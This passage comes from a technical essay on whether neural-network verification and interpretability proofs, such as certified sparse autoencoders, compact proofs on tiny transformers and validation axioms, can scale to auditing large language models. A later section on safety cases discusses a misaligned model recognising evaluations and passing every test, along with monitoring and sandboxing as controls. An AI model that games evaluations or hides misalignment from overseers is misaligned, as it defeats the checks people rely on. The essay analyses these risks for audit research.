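A statistical study found the opposite trend with depth. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. In Llama 3 8B, the altered model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 0.8% of the time when they replaced layer 4's activations and 67% of the time when they replaced layer 30's. Later layers had better reconstructions and amplified errors less. In GPT-2 small, depth made little difference. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept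 only the 64 most active features at every layer, which may not suit how each autoencoder was trained and may partly explain the very poor results at early layers.

The two studies measure different things. An average effect on predictions can be small in a late layer even if one entry of the reconstruction is far off at some point in a box. The average is also far easier to certify. Using about 5,000 text samples, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proved a limit on Llama's average loss for layer 30 that was lower than the loss from random guessing. Testing Llama directly on the same samples gave a tighter limit, but that test provides no information about the autoencoder.

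### Retraining the replacement

Ladner and Althoff then applied the idea behind certified training to the replacement network by retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the verifier's error set. The median certified gap fell by about 90%, from roughly 520 to 50. The average number of active features on the original sentences fell from 74 to 14, although about 5,600 features could still become active somewhere in the box.

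A gap of 50 is still very large, given that the median box at this layer extends only 0.69 in each direction along its widest side. The researchers also tested boxes with the same radius in every dimension to see how region size affects the result. They used these boxes to compare the original autoencoder with versions retrained on attacks or on the verifier's error set.

| Radius | Original | Retrained on attacks | Retrained on error sets |
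|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 41 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Retraining nearly tripled the certified gap at the smallest radius, where the result depends mostly on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations. As with certified image classifiers, improving the worst case made the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied the certified gap by 160 for the original autoencoder and by about 190 for the one retrained on error sets.

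The number of features guaranteed to stay in the top 20 may matter more to an auditor. The verifier computes the lowest and highest input that each feature can receive in the box. A top-20 feature is provably safe if fewer than 20 other features have a maximum that reaches its minimum. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 met this condition. That is a weak basis for deciding whether to block a request, although the paper's abstract says that retraining restores an interpretation auditors can act on.

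The two or three certified features are a lower limit, because a better test might certify more. Suppose one feature's input is $3 + t$ and another's is $2 + t$, with $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. The first is always larger by 1, but comparing ranges can't show this because the ranges, 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, overlap. Bounding the difference between the two inputs would show it with little extra computation.

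### How much of the instability belongs to the model

If a model processes two versions of a sentence differently, a faithful replacement should show different features for each. GPT-2 changed its most likely next token for 21% of the minor rewordings, so some of the change in features comes from the model. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of safe features after retraining mainly to the model, because the retrained autoencoder matches it much more closely.

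The evidence doesn't settle this. The retrained autoencoder's certified gap is still about 70 times the median radius of the boxes, so errors in the replacement could also reorder the features. The 21% counts changes in one output on real sentences, whereas the overlap figures come from attacks on activations inside a box, so the 21% can't be read as a share of the instability. A model can also change internally and give the same answer, or change its answer because two tokens were almost tied. A more direct test would compare the features on real rewordings that changed the model's answer with those on rewordings that did not. If the features changed just as much when the answer stayed the same, replacement error would be a more likely cause, though harmless changes inside the model could produce the same result.

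Retraining can fix errors in the replacement. But if the model itself is unstable, even a perfect replacement would give different readings for different wordings, and the auditor would need to examine each wording or a much smaller region.

### Chaining the layers together

All these bounds start from a box of activations at one layer, which the researchers built from the rewordings they ran. Other rewordings could produce activations outside it. To cover every combination of synonyms, Ladner and Althoff plan to start with a box around the input vectors of all the permitted words and follow it through the model. If $H_{k-1}$ is the box entering block $k$, the verifier must show that

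$$\text{block}_k(H_{k-1}) \subseteq H_k ,$$

so that every possible output of the block lies inside the next block's box. It must also certify a small gap for the replacement network in each block. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, with boxes as the contracts, so the work would grow in proportion to the number of blocks.

The certificates for individual blocks cannot yet be chained together, because the certified output of one block does not fit inside the box for the next. At GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small, which Ladner and Althoff describe as "still a bit too small". In the test with equal radii, increasing the radius fivefold multiplied the certified gap by more than 100. The boxes in that test differ from the ones they drew around rewordings, so the same factor may not apply, but the result suggests that the fivefold shortfall matters a great deal.

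Enlarging one box widens the range of the block's outputs, which may no longer fit into the next box. If each box had to be 1.5 times as wide as the one before, the boxes would be about 130 times as wide after 12 blocks. The researchers suggest giving the verifier more time to tighten its bounds on each output, or retraining blocks of the language model so that their outputs vary less. Only a developer could do the retraining, since an outside auditor has to examine the model as released.

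## Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verifiers in the previous section checked explanations that researchers had already found. An explanation might also save a verifier work by showing which cases it can skip. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They tried to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs with as little computation as possible.

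Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any model with the right architecture, never returns a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one model. The argument is short, so the number of operations in the run serves as the proof's length.

Gross and colleagues measure how well someone understands a model by the length of a proof about its accuracy and the tightness of the lower bound it establishes. They use both because a program that always returns zero gives a very short proof but a useless bound, while running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but a very long proof. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high lower bound with a short computation. The result is a claim about accuracy on uniformly random inputs that is proven rather than statistically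 estimated.

### Finding the largest of K numbers

The models read $K$ whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In the main experiments, $K$ is 4. Each model has one attention head, no MLP, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 8,320 parameters in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

Because the model has only one layer, its weights multiply out into three tables of 64 rows and 64 columns, plus small corrections for position. The attention table gives how strongly the last number attends to each number. The copying table gives how much attending to a number adds to each answer's score, and the direct table gives how much the last number adds by itself. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it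 gets by about 3.4, so for the input 9, 12, 10, 11 the head puts about 71% of its attention on the 12.

Brute force runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and each additional number in the input multiplies that by 64.

The first shortcut needs only three different numbers at a time. Let $m$ be the largest number, $q$ the last, $r$ and $s$ the other two, and $c$ a wrong answer. Attention takes a weighted average, and multiplying through by the total weight leaves one term per number. Ignoring position, $c$ scores at least as high as $m$ only if

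$$T(m) + T(q) + T(r) + T(s) \ge 0 .$$

The left-hand side is the average of $T(m)+T(q)+2T(r)$ and $T(m)+T(q)+2T(s)$, so it is negative if both of these are. The model therefore answers correctly whenever it is correct with $r$ in both places and with $s$ in both places. The program checks these simpler sequences, assuming the worst order for each.

The next shortcut is to check only two numbers at a time. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the program can assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as an error. It did so for about 6.9% of sequences in the model the researchers studied most closely.

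The program also minimises some terms separately, even when they depend on each other. If one term is $y$ and another is $-y$, with $y$ between 0 and 10, their sum is always 0, but their separate minima add up to $-10$. The researchers reduce this gap by moving the average effect of $y$ from one term to the other before minimising. Without that correction, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

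The attention table is almost exactly one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which allows a further shortcut. The program computes this product exactly and bounds the remainder. The product's singular value is about 620 times the next largest.

The table shows averages over the 151 models, where $v$ is the number of possible inputs per position (64) and $d$ is the model's width (32).

| Proof | Order of growth | Operations | Proved accuracy |
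|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | $v^3K^2$ | $3.4\times10^{7}$ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | $2.1\times10^{6}$ | 70.2% |
| Remainder of attention table bounded, with some multiplication | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $4.2\times10^{6}$ | 67.5% |
| Remainder bounded without multiplying matrices | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2.1\times10^{6}$ | 31.6% |

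The last two proofs reduce the work on the attention table but not the total work at this size. The $v^2d$ term remains because the researchers found no way to bound the copying table that took less computation than multiplying it out. At a given proof length, models whose attention table was closer to a single product tended to get tighter bounds, which suggests that a more faithful explanation helps.

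The savings are much larger for longer inputs. For $K = 20$, brute force would take about $4\times10^{44}$ operations. Checking three numbers at a time takes about 540 million operations and proves that the average accuracy is at least 88.4%. The researchers estimate the true accuracy at 99.5%.

### Compounding structureless errors

The final drop in the table, from 67.5% to 31.6%, comes from the remainder of the attention table. This remainder is mostly a product of four matrices whose entries look like random noise. To use the explanation, the program needs a limit on how much the remainder can favour one number over another. The next table gives several such limits for one model, and its right-hand column divides each limit by the typical increase in attention score when a number rises by 1.

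| Method | Largest difference | In steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound row by row, with some multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row by row, without multiplying matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 | 400 |

The true remainder is too small to matter much. But if the program can only prove that it is at most 97, it cannot show that the head favours the largest number unless the others are at least about 14 lower. Only a little over a third of random sequences have such a gap.

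Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. The explanation does not account for a small part of each matrix. A prover who doesn't know how these parts combine has to assume the worst case, and the resulting bound on the error can be larger than the effect being explained.

The row-by-row limit has the same form as interval propagation. If $a$ is a row of numbers and $B$ a matrix, then

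$$\text{spread}(aB) \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k|\,\text{spread}(B_k),$$

where $B_k$ is row $k$ of $B$ and the spread is the difference between a row's largest and smallest entries. Replacing spreads with interval widths gives the earlier formula for how intervals widen from layer to layer, so the same loss of cancellation multiplies at each step.

A verifier's intervals are wide because the inputs vary, and it can narrow them by splitting the input region. The residues, however, are fixed numbers, and multiplying the matrices would give their exact combined effect. The limit is loose because the proof leaves out that multiplication to stay short. CROWN multiplies linear layers out, so it avoids this source of looseness.

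A longer computation can tighten either kind of bound, but a compact proof needs a short reason why the residues cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no such reason a person could understand. They suggest settling for the kind of heuristic explanation described earlier.

### Modular addition, permutations and a language model

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a transformer with an MLP. Their models have one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 200,000 parameters, and add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, meaning that they give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The researchers found that the neurons approximate an integral:

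$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of $\phi$. The slope of the main part of the curve never exceeds 2, so the spacing of the rectangles limits the error for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. The proof therefore doesn't require running the model on all 3,481 pairs.

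In the main model, this proved that the relative error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues knew no efficient way to account for that. Their bound also applies to the MLP's output, so it is weaker than a proof that the model adds correctly.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Their explanation describes an idealised network so symmetrical that one forward pass is enough to check it on every pair. The verification program then computes an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.

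This method took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and proved nothing for about half. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the explanation. For the 55 networks where the researchers found no mismatch, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%.

A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same task gave a limit of zero for all 100 networks. Experiments that altered the networks' activations had seemed to support that explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a model for which the explanation could not be true. A tight proof is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those experiments. A failed proof counts less against an explanation, because the prover may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

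All these proofs required people to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. If layer $l$ can magnify a change by at most $K_l$ and the crosscoder introduces a new error of at most $e_l$ there, the total error satisfies

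$$E_l \le K_l E_{l-1} + e_l .$$

With $K_l = 2$ and $e_l = 1$ at every layer, the limit reaches 1,023 after ten layers. On a story-writing model with about 33 million parameters, the recipe gave informative limits within single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while reconstruction error rose by 20%. But in the middle layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty preserved only half as much of the model's performance as the original. Certified training similarly gives up some ordinary accuracy to make networks easier to check.

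In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. They describe scaling it to much larger models as an open problem.

### Axioms for a mechanistic interpretation

A less demanding approach is to test an explanation step by step on sample inputs. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) draw on abstract interpretation to define what such an explanation must satisfy. They divide a network $T$ into components $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and require the explanation to have matching steps $H_1, \dots, H_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after component $i$ into readable symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations.

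In the table, $T_{1..i}$ means the first $i$ components in sequence and $T_{>i}$ the rest. Each equation must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ for a random input $x$.

| Axiom | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_{1..i}(x)) = H_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | The first $i$ steps predict the network's state |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_{1..i}(x)) = H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{1..i-1}(x)))$ | Step $i$ predicts the next state from the network's actual state |
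| Prefix replaceability | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | Substituting the first $i$ steps preserves the answer |
| Component replaceability | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{1..i-1}(x)))))$ | Substituting step $i$ alone preserves the answer |

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step looks fairly reliable, but the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

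The main test case was a two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 parameters. It takes a logical formula with ten clauses of two terms each and up to five variables, and predicts whether any assignment of true and false satisfies it. The explanation is that the first layer groups the terms into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then respond to particular assignments. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model outputs "satisfiable".

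The clause-reading step matched the network on every test formula. Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the neurons, a set of decision trees and a simpler list of assignments. At 95% confidence, the trees were wrong about the neurons' combined state on up to 18.2% of formulas, and the list on up to 30.9%. But substituting the list changed at most 0.29% of the model's answers, compared with 1.3% for the trees, so a test of answers alone would have favoured the less accurate description.

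The results also depend on how finely the researchers compare internal states. For a modular-addition model, an existing explanation passed perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, one step failed on essentially every input.

The axioms resemble abstract interpretation, but an explanation that satisfies them may not be a sound abstraction, because they allow it to be wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The checks therefore establish how often an explanation is wrong, with the same limits as other sampling.

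### Comparison with cheaper methods

For four numbers, brute force can establish the exact accuracy without the explanation. By the operation count above, this would take about 14 seconds on the processor assumed earlier. Brute force is impossible for 20 numbers, but testing the model on 10,000 random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.15 percentage points.

The 20-number proof provides a guarantee that sampling cannot. The program certifies sequences in groups, so the guarantee holds for every sequence in a certified group, even one chosen by an adversary. On average, this is a region claim covering about $10^{36}$ sequences.

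However, that proof depends more on the model's simple design than on what the model learned. It uses the way a single attention layer averages its inputs, and the fact that position has little effect. Using more of the explanation cuts the computation by a factor of about 32 but lowers the proved accuracy from 88.4% to 56.1%. The longer proof already takes less than two minutes, so the reduction has little practical value at this model size. The comparison with brute force also doesn't show whether a general-purpose verifier could do as well.

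Proof length doesn't include the work of finding the explanation. The program in the shorter proofs needs a table of how far below the largest number the others must be. Gross and colleagues note that the simplest way to compute this table takes longer than brute force, although they expect it to be easy to speed up. The programs for the permutation networks also start with labels describing what each neuron does. An auditor would have to produce the table or labels before a shorter proof could save any time.

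## Whether verification's record predicts the cost of audits

Verification's measurements forecast the cost of auditing a large language model only if the following argument holds:

1. A strong audit has to establish that no input in some range causes a fault.
2. Establishing this takes as much work as verifying the same property.
3. That work grows faster than the model does, unless the model has structure that a proof can exploit.
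4. Strong audits of the largest models will therefore stay out of reach until someone finds such structure in them or builds it in.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, but each of them faces a serious objection.

### Audits that do not cover every input

Many audits don't need to cover every input, because one failing prompt is enough to show that a failure exists, and a random sample is enough to estimate how often it occurs. Some developers of verifiers also accept less than a proof on large networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method called conformal prediction, which scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

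Whether a low fault rate is enough depends on how much harm a single fault can do. Suppose a model answers a billion prompts a day, and an auditor has shown that fewer than one in a million causes a fault. The model could still produce nearly 1,000 faults a day. That may be tolerable if the faults are invented citations, but not if they are help with building a weapon. Some people would also try deliberately to get that help, and a rate measured on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. The objection therefore holds for most everyday audits, but not for audits meant to rule out catastrophes.

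Neel Somani, who built the verified quotation-mark circuit described earlier, proposes something in between. He thinks no foreseeable technique could prove that a model never produces harmful output, but he still wants proofs about narrower ranges of input. He compares this to debugging a web browser, where engineers can prove that a particular routine uses memory safely even though nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash. Somani wants auditors of a language model to trace a fault to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and then prove that, throughout a stated range of inputs, the fault is gone and the model's other behaviour is intact.

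Part of his plan is to look for regions where the network follows a single formula. In the two-neuron network from earlier, both neurons are on wherever $a \ge |b|$, and the output is exactly $2a$. Checking a property in that region takes no search. But the two-neuron network has four such regions, so twenty copies of it have $4^{20}$, or about a trillion. An auditor could check a few important regions this way, but not all of them.

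Even for a narrow range of inputs, the proof also has to cover the whole model. To show that changing one mechanism removes a fault, someone has to rule out every other route to that fault. Somani's model had such a route, since it could still do the quotation-mark task with the selected attention heads switched off. He expects a formal search to expose these bypasses, but that search is a verification query on the whole model. Narrowing the input range makes the query easier, mainly because fewer neurons are unstable, but it remains the same kind of problem.

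### Evidence short of proof

An auditor may also accept evidence that makes a fault unlikely without excluding it. AI companies' own safety cases rely on such evidence. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from a series of claims graded by likelihood. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four weaker ones, graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how the company trained the models in question, and on its tests of their alignment.

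Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is misaligned and gives it three tests. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one passes each test 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, passing all three lowers the suspicion to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2^3}{0.2 \times 0.2^3 + 0.8} \approx 0.2\% .$$

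But a misaligned model that recognises one test might recognise them all. If such a model passes either all three tests or none, passing all three lowers the probability that a model is misaligned only to 4.8%, about 24 times the figure for independent tests. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its case, which is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

Other claims in the report concern harm that the company could prevent even if a model were misaligned, for example by monitoring its internal use, running it in a sandbox or reviewing its code changes. The work these measures take depends more on how people use the model than on how many parameters it has. Much of the appeal of unsound evidence is that it can avoid the steep growth in work that verifiers face as models get larger.

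In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

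The evidence therefore supported a conclusion about harm from models of limited ability, but not the stronger conclusion that the models were free of misalignment, which is closer to a region claim. Support for the first conclusion will also decline as models become more capable.

A second review suggests that better access does not remove this kind of uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of them.

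Unsound arguments have an advantage over proofs because they can carry over to new models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant its assessment of two Claude models to apply to future models within a specified scope. A verifier's proof covers one set of weights, so someone has to run the verifier again after further training.

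An auditor who only needs to argue that a risk is low can therefore do so without the work that verification requires. More test results can't replace that work when the auditor makes a claim about every input in a region, because any finite set of tests could miss a fault on an untested input.

### Structure in trained networks

The theorems about hard verification problems concern networks constructed to be hard, and companies don't train networks to be hard to verify. The competition record partly supports this objection, because verifiers did better on VGG16 than on far smaller transformers, so the difficulty depends on more than size.

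Even for a very large model, a single set of bounds would be affordable. CROWN's work is roughly that of a forward pass multiplied by the number of neurons. Take the 100-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier, with 80 layers of 40,000 MLP neurons each, and a prompt of 20 tokens:

$$\underbrace{2\times10^{12}}_{\text{forward pass}} \times \underbrace{6.4\times10^{7}}_{\text{neurons}} \approx 1.3\times10^{20} \text{ multiplications.}$$

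This estimate ignores the extra work that attention requires. The processor assumed in earlier sections would take about five months, and a thousand such processors would take a few hours.

But such bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything about a region of useful size. Ladner and Althoff could not yet chain their certificates through the 12 blocks of GPT-2, and the example model has 80. The work of tightening the bounds can grow exponentially.

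How fast it would grow for a large language model is unknown, because verifiers have hardly been tested on large networks with many varying inputs. Among the competition benchmarks whose sizes Ladner and colleagues list, only VGG16's uses a network with more than ten million parameters and lets more than 308 input numbers vary. A 20-token prompt enters the example model as 200,000 numbers. The competition's vision transformer benchmarks let every pixel change, but their networks are more than a million times smaller than the example model. Extrapolating a growth rate from these results to the largest models would be a guess.

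The record is more informative about why some large problems were easy. In those cases few inputs varied, few neurons were unstable, contracts lost little precision, or training had restricted the network in advance. A proof can exploit all of these forms of structure, so they fit the argument's third statement. The objection shows that trained networks may contain more such structure than the theorems suggest, and that we can't tell how much from the parameter count.

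### What AI labour makes cheaper

Verification used to take a lot of expert time, but AI systems can now do much of the work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second of 13 tools in the 2026 competition and received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came 11th, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the main benchmarks.

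Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that other verifiers already used, such as zonotopes, optimised slopes and branch and bound, though its developers think their solver for the branching step may be new. It ran on the same type of machine as alpha-beta-CROWN, within the same time limits, and finished behind it. So the AI system greatly reduced the labour of building a competitive verifier, but there is no sign that it changed how computation grows with problem size.

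AI systems have also become good at writing proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work has historically taken experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the libraries' fuzz-test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

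These region claims cover enormous regions. A file of just under 64 megabytes can take more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ forms, far more than the number of 20-token prompts counted earlier. The proofs are still manageable. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions takes roughly 600,000 of those lines, or about 33 per instruction, however many inputs it accepts.

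Ordinary programs allow short proofs because they repeat the same steps. Suppose a loop copies a file into memory one byte at a time, and checks before each step that there is still room. The check prevents every step from writing past the end of the available memory, so one short argument covers files of every length. A programmer put the check there to prevent such writes. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network individually, so there is usually no similar reason behind them for a prover to write down.

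Applying the same method to the software that runs a language model would not extend the result to the model itself. The software is small compared with the model and reads the model's weights as data. Claude could perhaps prove that the software never crashes, but an auditor would learn nothing from that proof about what the model writes.

Mathematics provides a second example of proofs written with little human labour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working for years on a version that a computer could check. The main argument already existed, and Claude did the work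 of writing it out in full.

For a neural network, finding an argument is separate work from computing its consequences. In the network made of twenty copies, noticing that the copies are independent cuts the proof from about 3.5 billion leaves to 60. An AI system that is good at noticing this kind of structure could therefore save an auditor a great deal of computation, and it might find structure that people would miss.

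But if the copies interacted in a way that no short argument could summarise, more labour would not help. The verifier would still have to check the same 3.5 billion leaves, even if an AI system wrote its code in an afternoon. Gross and colleagues suspect that many of the small errors in their compact proofs cancel for no reason a person could understand. If no short reason exists at all, an AI prover could not find one either. Nobody knows how often large trained models lack such short reasons, so cheap AI labour is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of failure, but not yet evidence that strong audits will become affordable.

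### Faults that nobody has defined

The largest difference between verification and auditing is that verification cannot begin without a precisely stated property. No one has agreed on a formal statement of "the model is not deceptive", which is the kind of conclusion people most want from an audit.

The collision-avoidance networks suit verifiers well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule, written by the software's engineers, that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The rule can be stated with only a range for each of five measurements and a condition on the network's scores.

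An attempt to do the same for deception might read

$$\text{for every prompt } x \in X \text{ and statement } s: \quad \text{asserts}(x,s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not disbelieves}(x,s) .$$

In words, the model never asserts something it represents internally as false. Each part of this raises a problem. A model that writes dialogue for a lying character asserts nothing, although its text contains false statements. A model can also deceive without asserting anything false, by leaving out important information. And "disbelieves" refers to the model's internal state, so someone has to decide which activations count as disbelief.

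An auditor could train one network to detect assertions and another to detect disbelief, then join both to the model and verify the combination. This would make the property precise, but a proof would cover only the detectors' outputs. If a detector missed some kind of deception, a deceptive model could still satisfy the property.

Some of the obstacles that Cordeiro and colleagues describe come from notation, and researchers have started to remove them. The competition's first property language, VNN-LIB, could not express conditions on hidden neurons or on several networks at once, and a one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines to write in it. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks. An auditor could therefore state a condition on a hidden layer by adding a second network, a copy of the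 first that ends at that layer.

A better notation does not help define the input region, however. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a property should cover only inputs the network could realistically receive, and that this set usually has no mathematical definition. Verifiers of image classifiers approximate it with small regions around known images. For a chatbot, the region would have to include every conversation in which deception would matter, and it's hard to see how anyone could list the example conversations needed to approximate it.

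Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an "embedding gap". People care about things in the world, but a network receives and returns lists of numbers, so a property of the numbers has to be translated before it means anything to people. This translation is simple for an aircraft's distance and speed, but it is most of the difficulty for text.

Cheap AI labour helps less with this problem than with the others. In the software project, the fuzz tests already treated a crash or a failed check as a fault, so Claude did not have to decide what counts as one. Deception has no equivalent of a crash, so even if an AI system proposed thousands of candidate definitions, people would have to judge whether any of them captured what they mean by deception.

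Verification's record starts from properties that someone has already written, so it doesn't measure how much work it takes to arrive at a good one. It therefore probably understates the total work an audit takes. The record also applies to fewer audits than the argument suggests. If nobody can say precisely what would count as a fault, an auditor can't make a region claim about it, however much work they put in. They may do better with interpretability, which can turn up something unexpected, than with a verifier, which checks only the property it is given.

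The verification field has a milder form of the same difficulty. Johnson, who helps organise the competition and develop NNV, promised in 2025 to set out where verification is useful and where it isn't. Tools can now prove many robustness properties, but the pixel limits in those properties are popular partly because they are easy to write down. An auditor of a language model would also be tempted to choose properties that are easy to write down. For example, the auditor could define an invented citation as one that doesn't appear in a catalogue. A proof that the model never produces one over some range of prompts would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether the model misleads people in ways that can't be checked against a catalogue.
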